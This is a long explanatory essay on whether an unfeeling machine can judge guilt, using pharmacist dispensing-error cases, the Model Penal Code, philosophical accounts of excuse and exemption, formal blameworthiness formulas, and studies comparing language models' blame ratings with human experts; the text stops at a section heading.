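# Can an Unfeeling Machine Judge Guilt, and Does Moral Responsibility Require Conscience?

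## What does it mean to find someone guilty?

To find someone guilty is to judge that they did wrong and deserve blame for it. Courts do this formally, with a verdict and a sentence, while families, employers and newspaper readers do it informally all the time. Until recently only humans made such judgements, and they bring feelings to them, such as resentment when someone harms them, indignation when someone harms another person, and guilt when they have done harm themselves. Computer programs can now read an account of a crime and give a reasoned opinion about who was at fault, but nobody has shown that the programs feel anything when they do so.

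Two questions follow. The first is whether a machine that reasons but feels nothing could recognise human wrongdoing, judge how much blame the wrongdoer deserves, and blame or condemn them. The second is whether a wrongdoer must have a conscience, or be able to feel guilt, to be morally responsible at all. The first is about the judge and the second is about the person judged, but an answer to either can make some answers to the other harder to defend. For example, anyone who excuses a remorseless killer because he cannot really grasp what he did will have some trouble explaining how a machine without remorse could grasp it.

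Much of the disagreement is about words. "Guilt", "responsible" and "logical" each have more than one meaning, and an argument that is sound for one meaning often fails for another. One case helps keep these meanings apart. A pharmacist hands over the wrong drug, and the patient takes it and dies.

In February 2014 Martin White, a pharmacist in Antrim, Northern Ireland, gave Ethna Walsh a box of propranolol, a beta-blocker, instead of prednisolone, the steroid prescribed for her lung disease. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Similar branding partly blamed for ‘devastating’ dispensing error*, the two boxes looked alike and stood next to each other on the shelf. Walsh took some of the tablets at home, had trouble breathing within moments, and died in hospital.

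### A status and a feeling

White pleaded guilty, and his lawyer told the court that he was "racked with guilt". The plea concerned the status of someone who is culpable, or whom a court has found culpable. The lawyer was describing the painful feeling of believing one has done wrong.

Legal guilt takes two forms. A verdict creates the first: once a court with the proper authority pronounces it, the defendant is guilty before the law and liable to punishment. The philosopher Herbert Morris, in the encyclopedia article *Guilt*, points out that a verdict is valid or invalid rather than true or false, because it does not state a fact. The second form, which Morris calls factual legal guilt, is what jurors look for evidence of before they reach a verdict. It normally requires a conscious act, a breach of the law, the capacity to appreciate the significance of the norms broken, and a guilty mind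 (*mens rea*). A court can be mistaken about any of these, so a person who did nothing can be guilty before the law until another court sets the verdict aside.

Morality has only factual guilt. Nobody becomes morally guilty by being judged so, and no authority can settle the question for good. Legal and moral guilt also cover different acts. Betraying a friend is usually not a crime, and Morris notes that a person who rightly breaks a wicked law is legally but not morally guilty.

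Some philosophers would reserve the word "guilt" for the moral status alone. Moral Apologetics' *Robert Adams, Finite and Infinite Goods*, a summary of a chapter by Adams, reports that he considers guilt an objective moral condition, not properly a feeling, and that other people may rightly recognise it even when the guilty person does not. But he grants that feelings of guilt can be a source of understanding about that objective fact. A being without such feelings might therefore lack a source that humans have, even though the fact would still be there for it to find.

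In Morris's description, a person who feels guilty is pained simply by having done wrong, turns inward the hostility they would have directed at anyone else who did the same, feels cut off from the people they are attached to, and carries a burden that presses them to confess and make amends. A person can also feel guilty without being guilty. A driver who could not have avoided hitting a child who ran into the road may feel guilty for years, and so may the survivor of a disaster. Philosophers dispute whether this is guilt in the full sense. Greenspan (1992), in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, lists three earlier answers. John Rawls denied that these were real guilt feelings, Gabriele Taylor allowed them where the person judges only that they caused the death, and Morris appealed to a "nonmoral" sense of guilt. Greenspan finds all three inadequate and argues that people can feel guilty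 without believing that they are.

Being found guilty without feeling guilty is more familiar than the reverse. Many convicted people believe that they are innocent or that the crime was their duty, or have never accepted the law's standards as their own.

Conscience is a person's capacity to judge their own conduct by moral standards and to be moved by that judgement. It usually works partly through the feeling of guilt, which includes both dread of doing wrong and pain at having done it.

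### Harm, wrong and culpability

When Judge Gordon Kerr sentenced White, he said that the damage and injury could not have been higher, but that White's culpability came from poor professional performance and did not amount to professional misconduct. These statements are consistent because culpability, or blameworthiness, is the degree to which a person deserves blame for a wrong, and the size of the harm does not determine it.

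Showing that someone caused harm does not establish that they are guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be blameworthy for it. A small child can also cause a disaster without being the kind of agent who is morally responsible for anything.

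A person can also do wrong without causing the harm that followed, as an earlier English case involving the same two drugs shows. Elizabeth Lee, a locum working ten-hour shifts without a break, dispensed propranolol instead of prednisolone to a 72-year-old woman, Carmel Sheller, who died three days later. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Former locum handed suspended jail term for dispensing error*, the judge said in April 2009 that Lee bore no factual or legal responsibility for the death, but he still gave her a suspended prison sentence for the dispensing error.

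### The ladder of mental states

How culpable someone is depends mostly on what they had in mind. The clearest scale for this is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute drew up for the US states. It recognises four mental states, ranked from most to least culpable. The table applies each one to a death, using a different version of the pharmacist example.

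| Mental state | The Code's test for causing a death | The pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the death is the person's conscious object | She wants the patient dead and picks a drug that will kill him |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the death is practically certain to follow | The right drug is out of stock and she will not lose the sale. She knows the substitute will almost certainly kill him, and would be glad if it did not |
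| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | She notices that the box looks wrong, thinks of the queue, and hands it over |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not, a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take | She gave up checking boxes against prescriptions long ago, and never notices |

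The purposeful pharmacist and the knowing one may make the same forecast but differ in what they are trying to do. The reckless pharmacist is aware of the risk, while the negligent one is unaware of a risk she should have seen. Under the Code, proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of purpose is enough when a law requires only negligence. Where a law names no mental state, the Code generally requires at least recklessness.

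The Code also applies the test separately to each material element of an offence (the conduct, the circumstances and the result), so one person can have a different mental state for each. All of these pharmacists hand over a box on purpose. One who is almost sure that it holds the wrong drug counts as knowing that it does, because the Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the opposite. She may still be only reckless about the death.

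Before the Code, American criminal statutes made guilt depend on whether an act was done "maliciously" or "wickedly". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to drop such words because they had no fixed meaning. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. One is New Hampshire, where the General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* keeps the Code's four terms and much of its wording.

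The replacement terms refer to aims, beliefs, risks and standards of conduct. The definitions do not mention malice, remorse or any other emotion, and they do not require the offender to know that the act is a crime. A person who has never felt guilt can therefore meet any of the definitions. Whether that person could also judge which definition someone else meets is a separate question, and the words "substantial", "unjustifiable" and "gross" leave much to interpretation.

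The British trade magazine Chemist + Druggist advised its readers that a simple picking error, such as supplying propranolol instead of prednisolone, would probably not count as gross or criminal negligence, but that a pharmacist who supplied 100mg of morphine sulfate on a prescription for 10mg might be convicted. White's offence fell under the Medicines Act 1968, and the charge described what he had supplied without mentioning any state of mind. The Model Penal Code allows some liability without proof of a guilty state of mind, mainly for minor violations and for offences under other statutes whose legislators plainly intended it. Morris is uneasy about convicting people who were not at fault. He thinks this is close to lying, because convicting them tells the public that they cared too little for the community's norms.

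Prosecutors sometimes bring much more serious charges. In Ohio, a hospital technician mixed a two-year-old's chemotherapy with 23.4 per cent sodium chloride instead of 0.9 per cent, and the child died. Drug Topics reported that a grand jury indicted the pharmacist, Eric Cropp, for manslaughter and reckless homicide. Under the Code, recklessness would mean that he saw a serious risk and went ahead.

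### Excuse and exemption

Two versions of the case remain. In one, the manufacturer puts the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled box. The pharmacist checks the box against the prescription, as she should, and hands it over. She has caused the death and failed to give the patient what she owed him, but she is not to blame. Under the Code, her mistake is a defence because it rules out the mental state the offence requires. Philosophers treat this as a matter of epistemic conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes as the cognitive or intellectual properties a person must have to be responsible for a given act.

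The last pharmacist is unable to feel guilt. This inability is separate from her level of culpability. She might act purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, or be blameless because of a bad delivery, and in every case she would feel nothing about it afterwards. The hard cases are the most culpable ones, such as when she kills the patient on purpose and is incapable of minding that she did.

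If she is not to blame, the reason must be of a different kind from the one that clears the pharmacist with the mislabelled box. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt, which he called the reactive attitudes, are responses to the good or ill will that people show, and that they rest on a demand for due regard. An excuse, like the pharmacist's, shows that the person met this demand after all, because the injury was an accident and they were not careless of anybody. Gary Watson later called the other kind of reason an exemption. An exempt person may have acted with every appearance of malice, but others cannot reasonably demand better of them. Strawson's examples include children, people with severe mental illness, and people "wholly lacking" in moral sense. He thought that others take an objective attitude towards such people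 and think about how to manage, treat or train them.

An excuse therefore removes blame for one act, while an exemption means no one can blame the person for anything. The excused pharmacist goes back to work, and her colleagues hold her to the same standards as before. An exemption would be a much bigger claim to make for the pharmacist who cannot feel guilt, and it is not obvious that she qualifies. Someone can be unable to feel guilt and still have a moral sense. She might understand that the patient had a right to his life, and might even be capable of pity.

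### Attributability and accountability

Susan Wolf argued that tracing a bad act to a person's bad values gives only a superficial kind of responsibility. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells her best-known example. JoJo, raised by a sadistic dictator, becomes the same sort of tyrant and wholly approves of himself. His cruelty is his own by any ordinary test, but his upbringing left him unable to appreciate fully what is wrong with it, and Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible. Watson answered her by distinguishing attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses their character or values, and they are accountable for it if resentment or sanction is a fitting response.

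Watson agreed that accountability raises questions of fairness, since it exposes a person to adverse treatment, but he disagreed that attribution is superficial. If we learn that a man tortures people because he values doing so, we learn something morally serious about him, regardless of what treatment would be fair.

The pharmacist who kills on purpose and feels no guilt looks like a clear case of attributability, provided that the killing expresses what she cares about. Whether she is also accountable is disputed. T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and others known as attributionists argue that others may hold her to account as long as the act reflects her judgements about what matters. Their opponents also require moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. The dispute then depends on whether someone who cannot feel guilt has that ability. Philosophical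 work on psychopathy and the law of insanity both bear on that question.

The negligent pharmacist poses a different problem for the attributionist. A habit of not checking may well show that she cares too little about her patients. A momentary lapse like White's, which his own side said was the only one in his twenty-four years of dispensing, is harder to read as an expression of anything.

### Four tasks and three kinds of machine

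"Assessing guilt" can mean establishing what happened and what the person had in mind, judging how culpable that makes them, blaming them, or condemning and sentencing them. White's case involved most of these tasks, and different people carried them out. The prosecutor set out the sequence of events, and an expert witness examined the pharmacy's procedures and found them deficient because they required no final check by a second member of staff. The judge graded White's culpability, then sentenced him to four months' imprisonment, suspended for two years, taking into account his guilty plea, his previous good character, and the loss of his career. A plea in 2016 cannot have changed how culpable White was in 2014, so the sentence clearly depended on more than culpability.

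Blame is harder to find in a court record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blame is a response that may follow the judgement that someone is responsible for something wrong, and philosophers disagree over whether it must be an emotion. Walsh's family might have blamed White even if the court had acquitted him, or forgiven him after it convicted him, so the verdict did not settle whether they blamed or forgave him.

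In *On Guilt, Responsibility and Punishment*, Ross (1975) holds that in both law and morality, guilt determines responsibility and responsibility determines punishment. In practice, though, judgments of guilt and decisions about punishment can be separated. After White's sentencing, the president of the Royal Pharmaceutical Society called for removing the threat of automatic prosecution, arguing that more pharmacists would then report their mistakes and learn from them. ISMP's *Failed check system for chemotherapy leads to pharmacist's "no contest" plea* (2009) raised the same worry in the United States. One can hold this view and still think the pharmacist culpable. Anyone may form an opinion about White's guilt, but only a court has the authority to make him legally guilty. A machine might therefore be good at reconstructing events and grading culpability but have no right to pass sentence.

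The phrase "purely logical machine" is also ambiguous. It can mean a system that deduces its conclusions from explicit rules. A programmer might write section 2.02 as a set of conditions and enter the facts about the pharmacist, and the program would return "reckless". The phrase can also mean a system that feels no emotion, however it reaches its conclusions. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns patterns from vast amounts of text and does not work through a rulebook, so it is not logical in the deductive sense even if it feels nothing. Finally, the phrase can mean a system with no emotion-like states at all. Fear narrows a person's attention to a threat and prepares them to escape, and an internal state of a machine might have some of the same effects without being felt. Such a state is called a functional emotion.

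A machine can have some of these properties without the others, which the phrase obscures. A rule-based sentencing program could carry a number labelled "indignation" that rises with each lie the defendant tells and lengthens the recommended term. It would deduce everything from explicit rules and feel nothing, yet have a crude functional emotion. An argument that judging guilt requires felt emotion counts against every unfeeling machine, including this program. If judging requires only the functions of emotion, such as keeping attention on the victim, then only machines that lack those functions are ruled out. A proof that no set of rules can define "gross deviation" would count against judging by deduction, but it wouldn't settle whether judging requires feeling.

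## Can culpability be worked out by rules and formulas?

When people judge how much blame someone deserves, they tend to ask the same few questions in much the same order. Psychologists have described that order since the 1980s, and computer scientists have turned parts of it into equations that a program can solve. These equations cover a good deal of the judgment, but somebody has to choose the numbers and standards each one needs. If they covered everything, a machine could grade culpability by arithmetic and its lack of feeling would not matter.

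### The questions people ask

The social psychologist Kelly Shaver set out one of the best-known accounts of how people assign blame in *The Attribution of Blame* (1985). An observer who hears about a harm asks whether a person caused it, knew what would follow, meant to do it, was forced to do it, and could appreciate that it was wrong. The answers settle how responsible the person is. The observer then considers any justification or excuse, and blames the person only after rejecting it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses Shaver's work to test language models, likewise treats responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame.

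In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe arranged the questions as a branching path. The observer notices that something has violated a norm, asks whether an agent caused it, and then asks whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons, because a surgeon and a mugger may both cut someone on purpose. If the act was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the harm, as a pharmacist has to check a customer's tablets and a stranger in the queue does not. The observer then asks whether the agent had the capacity to prevent the harm.

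*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) tested this path on mock jurors who divided the fault for accidental harms among three parties. The researchers left out the question about reasons, since nobody in the stories had meant any harm, and treated the others as yes-or-no questions. When two parties' answers differed, the path reliably predicted which would get more of the fault. The prediction that two parties with the same answers would get similar shares had only weak support. Yes-or-no questions seem to rank people by fault without determining how much each should get. For example, two people may both have had the duty and the capacity to prevent a harm, but one may have come much closer to preventing it.

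In experiments published in 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that people also distinguish between two judgements that are often both called "blame". He gave them short stories that varied in what a person wanted, what the person believed would happen, and what did happen. People's ratings of how wrong the act was depended largely on the person's state of mind. Their ratings of how much punishment the person deserved also depended on whether the person had caused harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take this as a reason for formal definitions to distinguish an act's prospects from its results.

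Cushman's finding bears on the problem that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called moral luck. Suppose two pharmacists each notice that a box looks wrong and hand it over anyway. One patient takes the tablets and dies, while the other reads the label at home and brings them back. Many people would punish the first pharmacist more, although both pharmacists did the same thing. If people are culpable only for what they control, the two are equally culpable, and it is hard to see why one deserves a heavier punishment. If results count as well, culpability depends partly on luck. The experiments suggest that people lean towards the first view when they think about wrongness and towards the second when they think about punishment, but they cannot settle whether people are right to do so.

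### Writing down who caused what

Calculating culpability first requires a precise description of causes. A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations for how some variables depend on others. Halpern (2014) uses a forest fire as an example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. One variable is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, a second is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and a third is 1 if the forest burns. The fire variable equals the larger of the other two if either spark is enough, or the smaller if the wood is so wet that it takes both. To find out what would have happened without the match, one sets the match variable to 0 and solves the other equations again, unchanged.

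The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the act, but it fails when there is a backup. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her, yet she plainly broke it. Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing some facts to be held fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause.

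People who agree on this definition can still disagree about a case, because the answer always depends on the model. If a model of someone's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking cannot be a cause in that model. Halpern counts this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better, and he thinks lawyers are usually arguing about that anyway.

Causation in this sense is all or nothing. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) added degrees. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. An act that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's six voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate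 wins 11–0, five other people must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

Chockler and Halpern then define blame using what the agent believed beforehand. The degree of blame is the agent's average degree of responsibility across all the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that one rifle holds a live bullet but not which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

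Chockler and Halpern's measure describes how blame spreads across a group, and it deliberately leaves out what the agents intended and what else they could have done. Their example is President Truman, who was certainly part of the cause of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But nobody can say whether his decision was reprehensible without considering the alternatives.

### A degree of blameworthiness

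Alternatives are central to the later definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Call what the agent did *a*, something else the agent could have done *a′*, and the bad outcome *φ*. The first step is to work out how much likelier the act made the outcome than the alternative would have:

δ = Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′), or 0 if that is negative.

Blame cannot depend on δ alone. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life and did nothing, so δ is 1, but people do not usually blame someone for declining to die. The second step therefore reduces δ according to how much more the alternative would demand of the person, which can include effort, time, danger and emotional upheaval.

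Degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

If the alternative would have cost no more than the act, the extra cost is 0 and there is no discount. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's extra cost excuses the agent. The agent's overall score for the outcome is the highest score that any alternative produces.

The formula can be applied to the reckless pharmacist using invented figures. Suppose that handing over the suspicious box unchecked carries a 0.10 risk of death, that checking it first would cut the risk to 0.01, and that checking takes 5 units of time and trouble while not checking takes none. Then δ is 0.09. With N at 6, the discount factor is (6 − 5)/6, or about 0.17, and her degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0.015. With N at 20, the factor is 0.75 and the result is 0.0675. With N at 100,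 the factor is 0.95 and the result is 0.0855. The score never reaches 0.09, however large N becomes. With her beliefs unchanged, the pharmacist is therefore more than five times as blameworthy when N is 100 as when it is 6.

The score depends only on what the agent could expect before acting. It is still 0.0675 if the patient brings the tablets back, and the lucky and unlucky pharmacists differ only in that one caused a death. The formula thus reflects the distinction that Cushman's subjects drew, but it does not determine how much the death should add to the punishment.

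Intention needs a separate definition. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if she would have had no reason to prefer the act had it made no difference to that outcome. The pharmacist who wants her patient dead would have no reason to hand over the drug if the patient were going to die anyway, so she intends the death. The pharmacist who only wants the sale would still hand it over for the money, so she does not intend the death. This definition reproduces the Model Penal Code's distinction between purpose and knowledge using only preferences and probabilities.

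The full definition has two more conditions. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if either of them were going to die anyway, so the rough test would wrongly imply that he intended neither death. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that together account for his motive. It also identifies the intended result as the best one the agent thought possible. If a patient dies during a risky operation, the surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived, but she intended recovery.

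Even so, the result can depend on how someone draws up the model, so a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each choose the model that helps their case. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In one variant, the side track loops back to the main line, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. If the model has separate variables for hitting that person and for their death, the bystander counts as intending the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the bystander counts as intending the death.

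Intention also plays no part in the blameworthiness score. If the two pharmacists hand over equally deadly drugs, with the same alternatives at the same cost, they get the same score whatever they intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep causation, blameworthiness and intention separate because they say it is not clear how to combine them. The law treats a purposeful killer as more culpable than a knowing one, but these definitions give no way to calculate the difference.

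### Learning the model from data

In these examples a person wrote the model by hand. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) tried to learn such models from records of decisions. Their program estimated how likely each combination of circumstances, choices and outcomes was, and used rules to exclude impossible ones. It could then infer what the decision-makers valued by assuming that people more often choose what they expect to be better. Finally, it applied Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.

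One dataset contained 100,000 artificial cases of lung cancer diagnosis. The rules reduced the 4,096 possible combinations of the variables to 52, which made the calculation easy. The program learned to prefer the recommended decision at every stage. When a patient died during diagnosis after the doctor had skipped a risky examination, the program assigned the doctor no blame for skipping it, because skipping it had made such a death less likely.

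The program's choice matched the majority's in all 30 scenarios of a small survey about trolley problems. Hammond and Belle then gave it a case in which a hundred people stood on the main track and the few on the side track might have been the agent's family. As the chance that they were family rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the program assigned more blame for killing the family by flipping the switch (from 0.264 to 0.554). It assigned less blame for letting the hundred die by doing nothing (from 0.153 to 0.110), because saving them was now more likely to kill the agent's family. Many people would share that partiality, but a strict utilitarian would say that the program had learned a common moral mistake.

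The third dataset came from more than 1,000 people playing a management game. Players did not clearly favour the strategies that left them happiest, which raised doubt about the method's assumption that choices reveal values. Hammond and Belle keep the assumption and suggest other explanations, such as players describing their strategies inaccurately. They also admit that measuring whether the blame scores are correct would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible without a large survey of opinion. Such a survey would only establish what people think about blame, and they can be wrong.

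### Repairs to the formula

Some of the trouble lies in the formula rather than the data. If every member of a firing squad has live bullets and is certain that the others will shoot, no member can make the death less likely, so δ is 0 for each of them and by this measure nobody is to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result when the agent really is certain, but point out that people rarely are. They are less comfortable with a case where every fisherman expects all the others to overfish. Each fisherman then has a low score for the collapse of the fish stock, although the group treated as one agent has a score close to 1.

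In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) finds it unacceptable that nobody in a firing squad should be responsible. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had already proposed a different test, based on whether the agent could have made their own act less likely to cause the harm. Beckers shows that this fails too. He describes an assassin who can turn on a switch wired to a bomb. Turning it on raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the chance that his own choice will count as its cause from 0.6 to 0.4, so by Braham and van Hees's test he does the right thing if he turns it on.

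Beckers combines the two tests and gives priority to the outcome. An agent who caused a harm is responsible if they believed they could have made it less likely, or could have made themselves less likely to cause it without making the harm itself any likelier. Each member of the firing squad is responsible under the second condition, because holding fire would not have made the death any likelier. To calculate a degree of responsibility, Beckers takes the difference in the probability of the harm and adds the difference in the probability of the agent causing it, multiplied by a weight, α. Somebody has to choose α, just as somebody has to choose N. He also treats responsibility as a step before blame and leaves defining blame to later work.

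More recent proposals are similarly modest. The responsibility score in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) is graded, but still relative to a model. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents, takes a list of declared duties as input, checks which of them each party breached, and reports breach and causation separately. It can therefore classify a party as negligent but not a cause of the harm, which is roughly what the judge decided about Elizabeth Lee and her dispensing error. The result is meant as evidence for courts and insurers, who would still have to apportion liability.

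### What the judge still has to supply

The formulas do not specify which outcomes are bad. If Bob could have shot Tom but does nothing, and Tom lives, Bob's degree of blameworthiness for Tom's being alive is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention this oddity themselves. They also say that a bystander who diverts the trolley is fully blameworthy for the one death, though other people might prefer the word "responsible", since saving five lives may justify the act. Somebody has to give the program the premises that death is bad and that some deaths are justified. A human judge needs those premises too, but usually has them before the trial begins.

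N is a premise of the same kind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. N is also the only part of the formula that can reflect how serious the harm is. If the pharmacist's shortcut raised the chance of a headache by 9 percentage points, instead of the chance of death, her score would be the same unless the judge changed N. Jurors who apply the Model Penal Code's test of recklessness have no numbers to use when they weigh the risk against the trouble of avoiding it.

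Costs raise a further difficulty, because the definition measures them by the agent's own preferences. If a second reckless pharmacist detested checking boxes, a check might cost her 15 units instead of the first pharmacist's 5. With N at 20, her score would be 0.0225 instead of 0.0675, so her laziness would reduce her blame. The obvious remedy is to use the costs that a reasonable person would feel, but then someone has to decide what is reasonable, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect people to disagree about that.

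The probabilities have the same problem, which affects how negligence is treated. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. By his own probabilities, he did not make the patient's death more likely, so he scores 0. They say the score should instead use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the literature. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar doctor and note that legal theories have appealed to three states of belief: what the agent believed before acting, should have believed, and believed afterwards.

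Applied to the reckless pharmacist and the negligent one, who stopped checking years ago and never noticed the box, the choice makes a large difference. With N at 20 and the earlier figures, the scores are:

| | By her own probabilities | By the probabilities she should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless pharmacist | 0.0675 | 0.0675 |
| Negligent pharmacist | 0 | 0.0675 |

Neither column matches the Model Penal Code, which places negligence one step below recklessness. A judge could use both columns and give extra weight to the first, but would have to decide how much. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) reports that English and US law are divided over whether negligence counts as mens rea. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) requires anyone applying its method to first choose between a model of culpability, which requires actual knowledge,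 and a model of negligence, which requires only that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable.

Going back to the day the negligent pharmacist gave up checking avoids the choice only if she realised then that someone might eventually die. In that case, the formula can score her decision using her own probabilities. If the thought never crossed her mind that day either, the problem remains.

None of these gaps has much to do with feeling. A person who sympathized deeply with the victim would still have to decide how many warnings a doctor must read. Emotional hardship is a partial exception, because the judge has to estimate how frightening or distressing the alternative would have been. Someone who has never been afraid might underestimate how hard it is to refuse an armed man, though they could learn something about it from people who have felt fear.

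The formulas handle many excuses well, but except when someone had no choice, they don't determine whether an agent is exempt from responsibility altogether. For the pharmacist whose supplier put the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled box, another look at the label would not have reduced the risk, so δ is 0. The formulas can also represent someone who had no choice, such as a person having an epileptic seizure, by listing only one possible action. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the question of free will and assume that agents always have choices. Beckers assumes that the agent had control, and for an AI system he counts any action that results from the correct operation of its program as meeting this condition.

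Anything with options, expectations and preferences can therefore have a score. A small child who swaps the labels on two boxes of tablets for fun would score 0 by the child's own probabilities. But an adult who could not have known the danger would have the same excuse, and the child loses it after learning that the tablets can kill. The child is still exempt because others cannot yet reasonably demand better. A programmer could multiply the score by 0 for exempt agents and by 1 for everyone else, but the program would only be recording a decision that someone had already made. Shaver's account at least includes the relevant question of whether the person could appreciate that the act was wrong.

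The formula handles this question badly, as the case of the pharmacist who cannot feel guilt shows. Suppose that an ordinary pharmacist would feel 3 units of guilt for handing over a suspicious box unchecked, and that the modeller counts this guilt as a cost of the act. Checking then costs her only 2 units more than not checking, and with N at 20 her score is 0.081. The pharmacist without a conscience feels no guilt, so checking costs her the full 5 units more, and her score is 0.0675. By the formula, she is less blameworthy because she would not feel guilty about doing wrong. Neither side would accept that reason, since people who would exempt her think she could not appreciate the wrong, and people who would blame her don't think her lack of guilt excuses her. If the modeller leaves guilt out of the costs, the two women get the same score, and the lack of a conscience makes no difference.

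## How do today's AI systems judge blame and guilt?

A large language model has no setting for N. Given an account of what the pharmacist did, it will produce an opinion on how much she is to blame, without first being told how burdensome it is to check a box or that death is bad. It has picked up some version of those standards in training. Since 2025, researchers have compared such opinions with those of ordinary people, psychologists and federal judges. The models often rank people by blame in roughly the same order as humans do. Models and humans agree less about how much blame people deserve, what their motives were, and what should happen to those at fault.

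### Grading responsibility and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) compared 32 language models with two experts in psychology on 7,639 questions. The questions are about stories, some based on classic psychology experiments and others rewritten from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one story, a general orders a practice strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but picks that building anyway, and the soldier under him also knows. The strike injures the workers. The model had to rate the responsibility of each of the three men as high, medium, low or absent, and then rate their blame on the same scale.

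Grok-4.3 did best, matching the experts' answers 58 per cent of the time, averaged over responsibility and blame. Random guessing would have matched 25 per cent. The experts had agreed with each other on 86.8 per cent of the questions, and the researchers dropped the rest. Even the best model therefore agreed with the experts much less often than they had agreed with each other, and it was presumably tested on the easier questions.

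Most models matched the experts' exact answers more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked the people in a story more accurately for blame. The researchers' explanation is that an exact level of blame depends on fine judgements about severity and mitigating circumstances, which a model can get wrong while still ranking the people correctly. The test of Malle's path on mock jurors had a similar result.

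Moderate agreement with the experts may not require much understanding. The researchers trained a small text classifier on the experts' answers, and it matched those answers on 43 per cent of the responsibility questions, about as often as one of the smaller language models did. They also looked inside five language models, all small by current standards (1 to 8 billion parameters), to find out whether the models represent the things a human observer would ask about.

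As a language model processes a story, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to determine from these numbers whether the person in the story acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. They then tested the probes on stories not used in training. The probes were most accurate on intention and duty, at close to 90 per cent in three of the models, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were less accurate on whether the person could have foreseen the harm.

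A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so the researchers also shifted the hidden states in the direction that a probe associated with a factor such as intention, and checked whether the verdict changed. Shifts towards intention or duty tended to raise responsibility and blame in all five models, and shifts away tended to lower them, provided that the researchers made the change between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the layers. Random shifts of the same size had this effect less reliably. Altering whether the person could have prevented the harm seldom had the effect that attribution theory predicts.

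This is better evidence than matching verdicts, because it connects the verdict to some of the reasons people would give for it. But it comes from small models, and the larger ones that agreed more with the experts may work differently. The study is also of little use for understanding mens rea. It defines intention as meaning to do the act, whatever result the person wanted, and foreknowledge as having known or been in a position to know. These definitions don't distinguish the reckless pharmacist from the negligent one.

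### Purpose and knowledge

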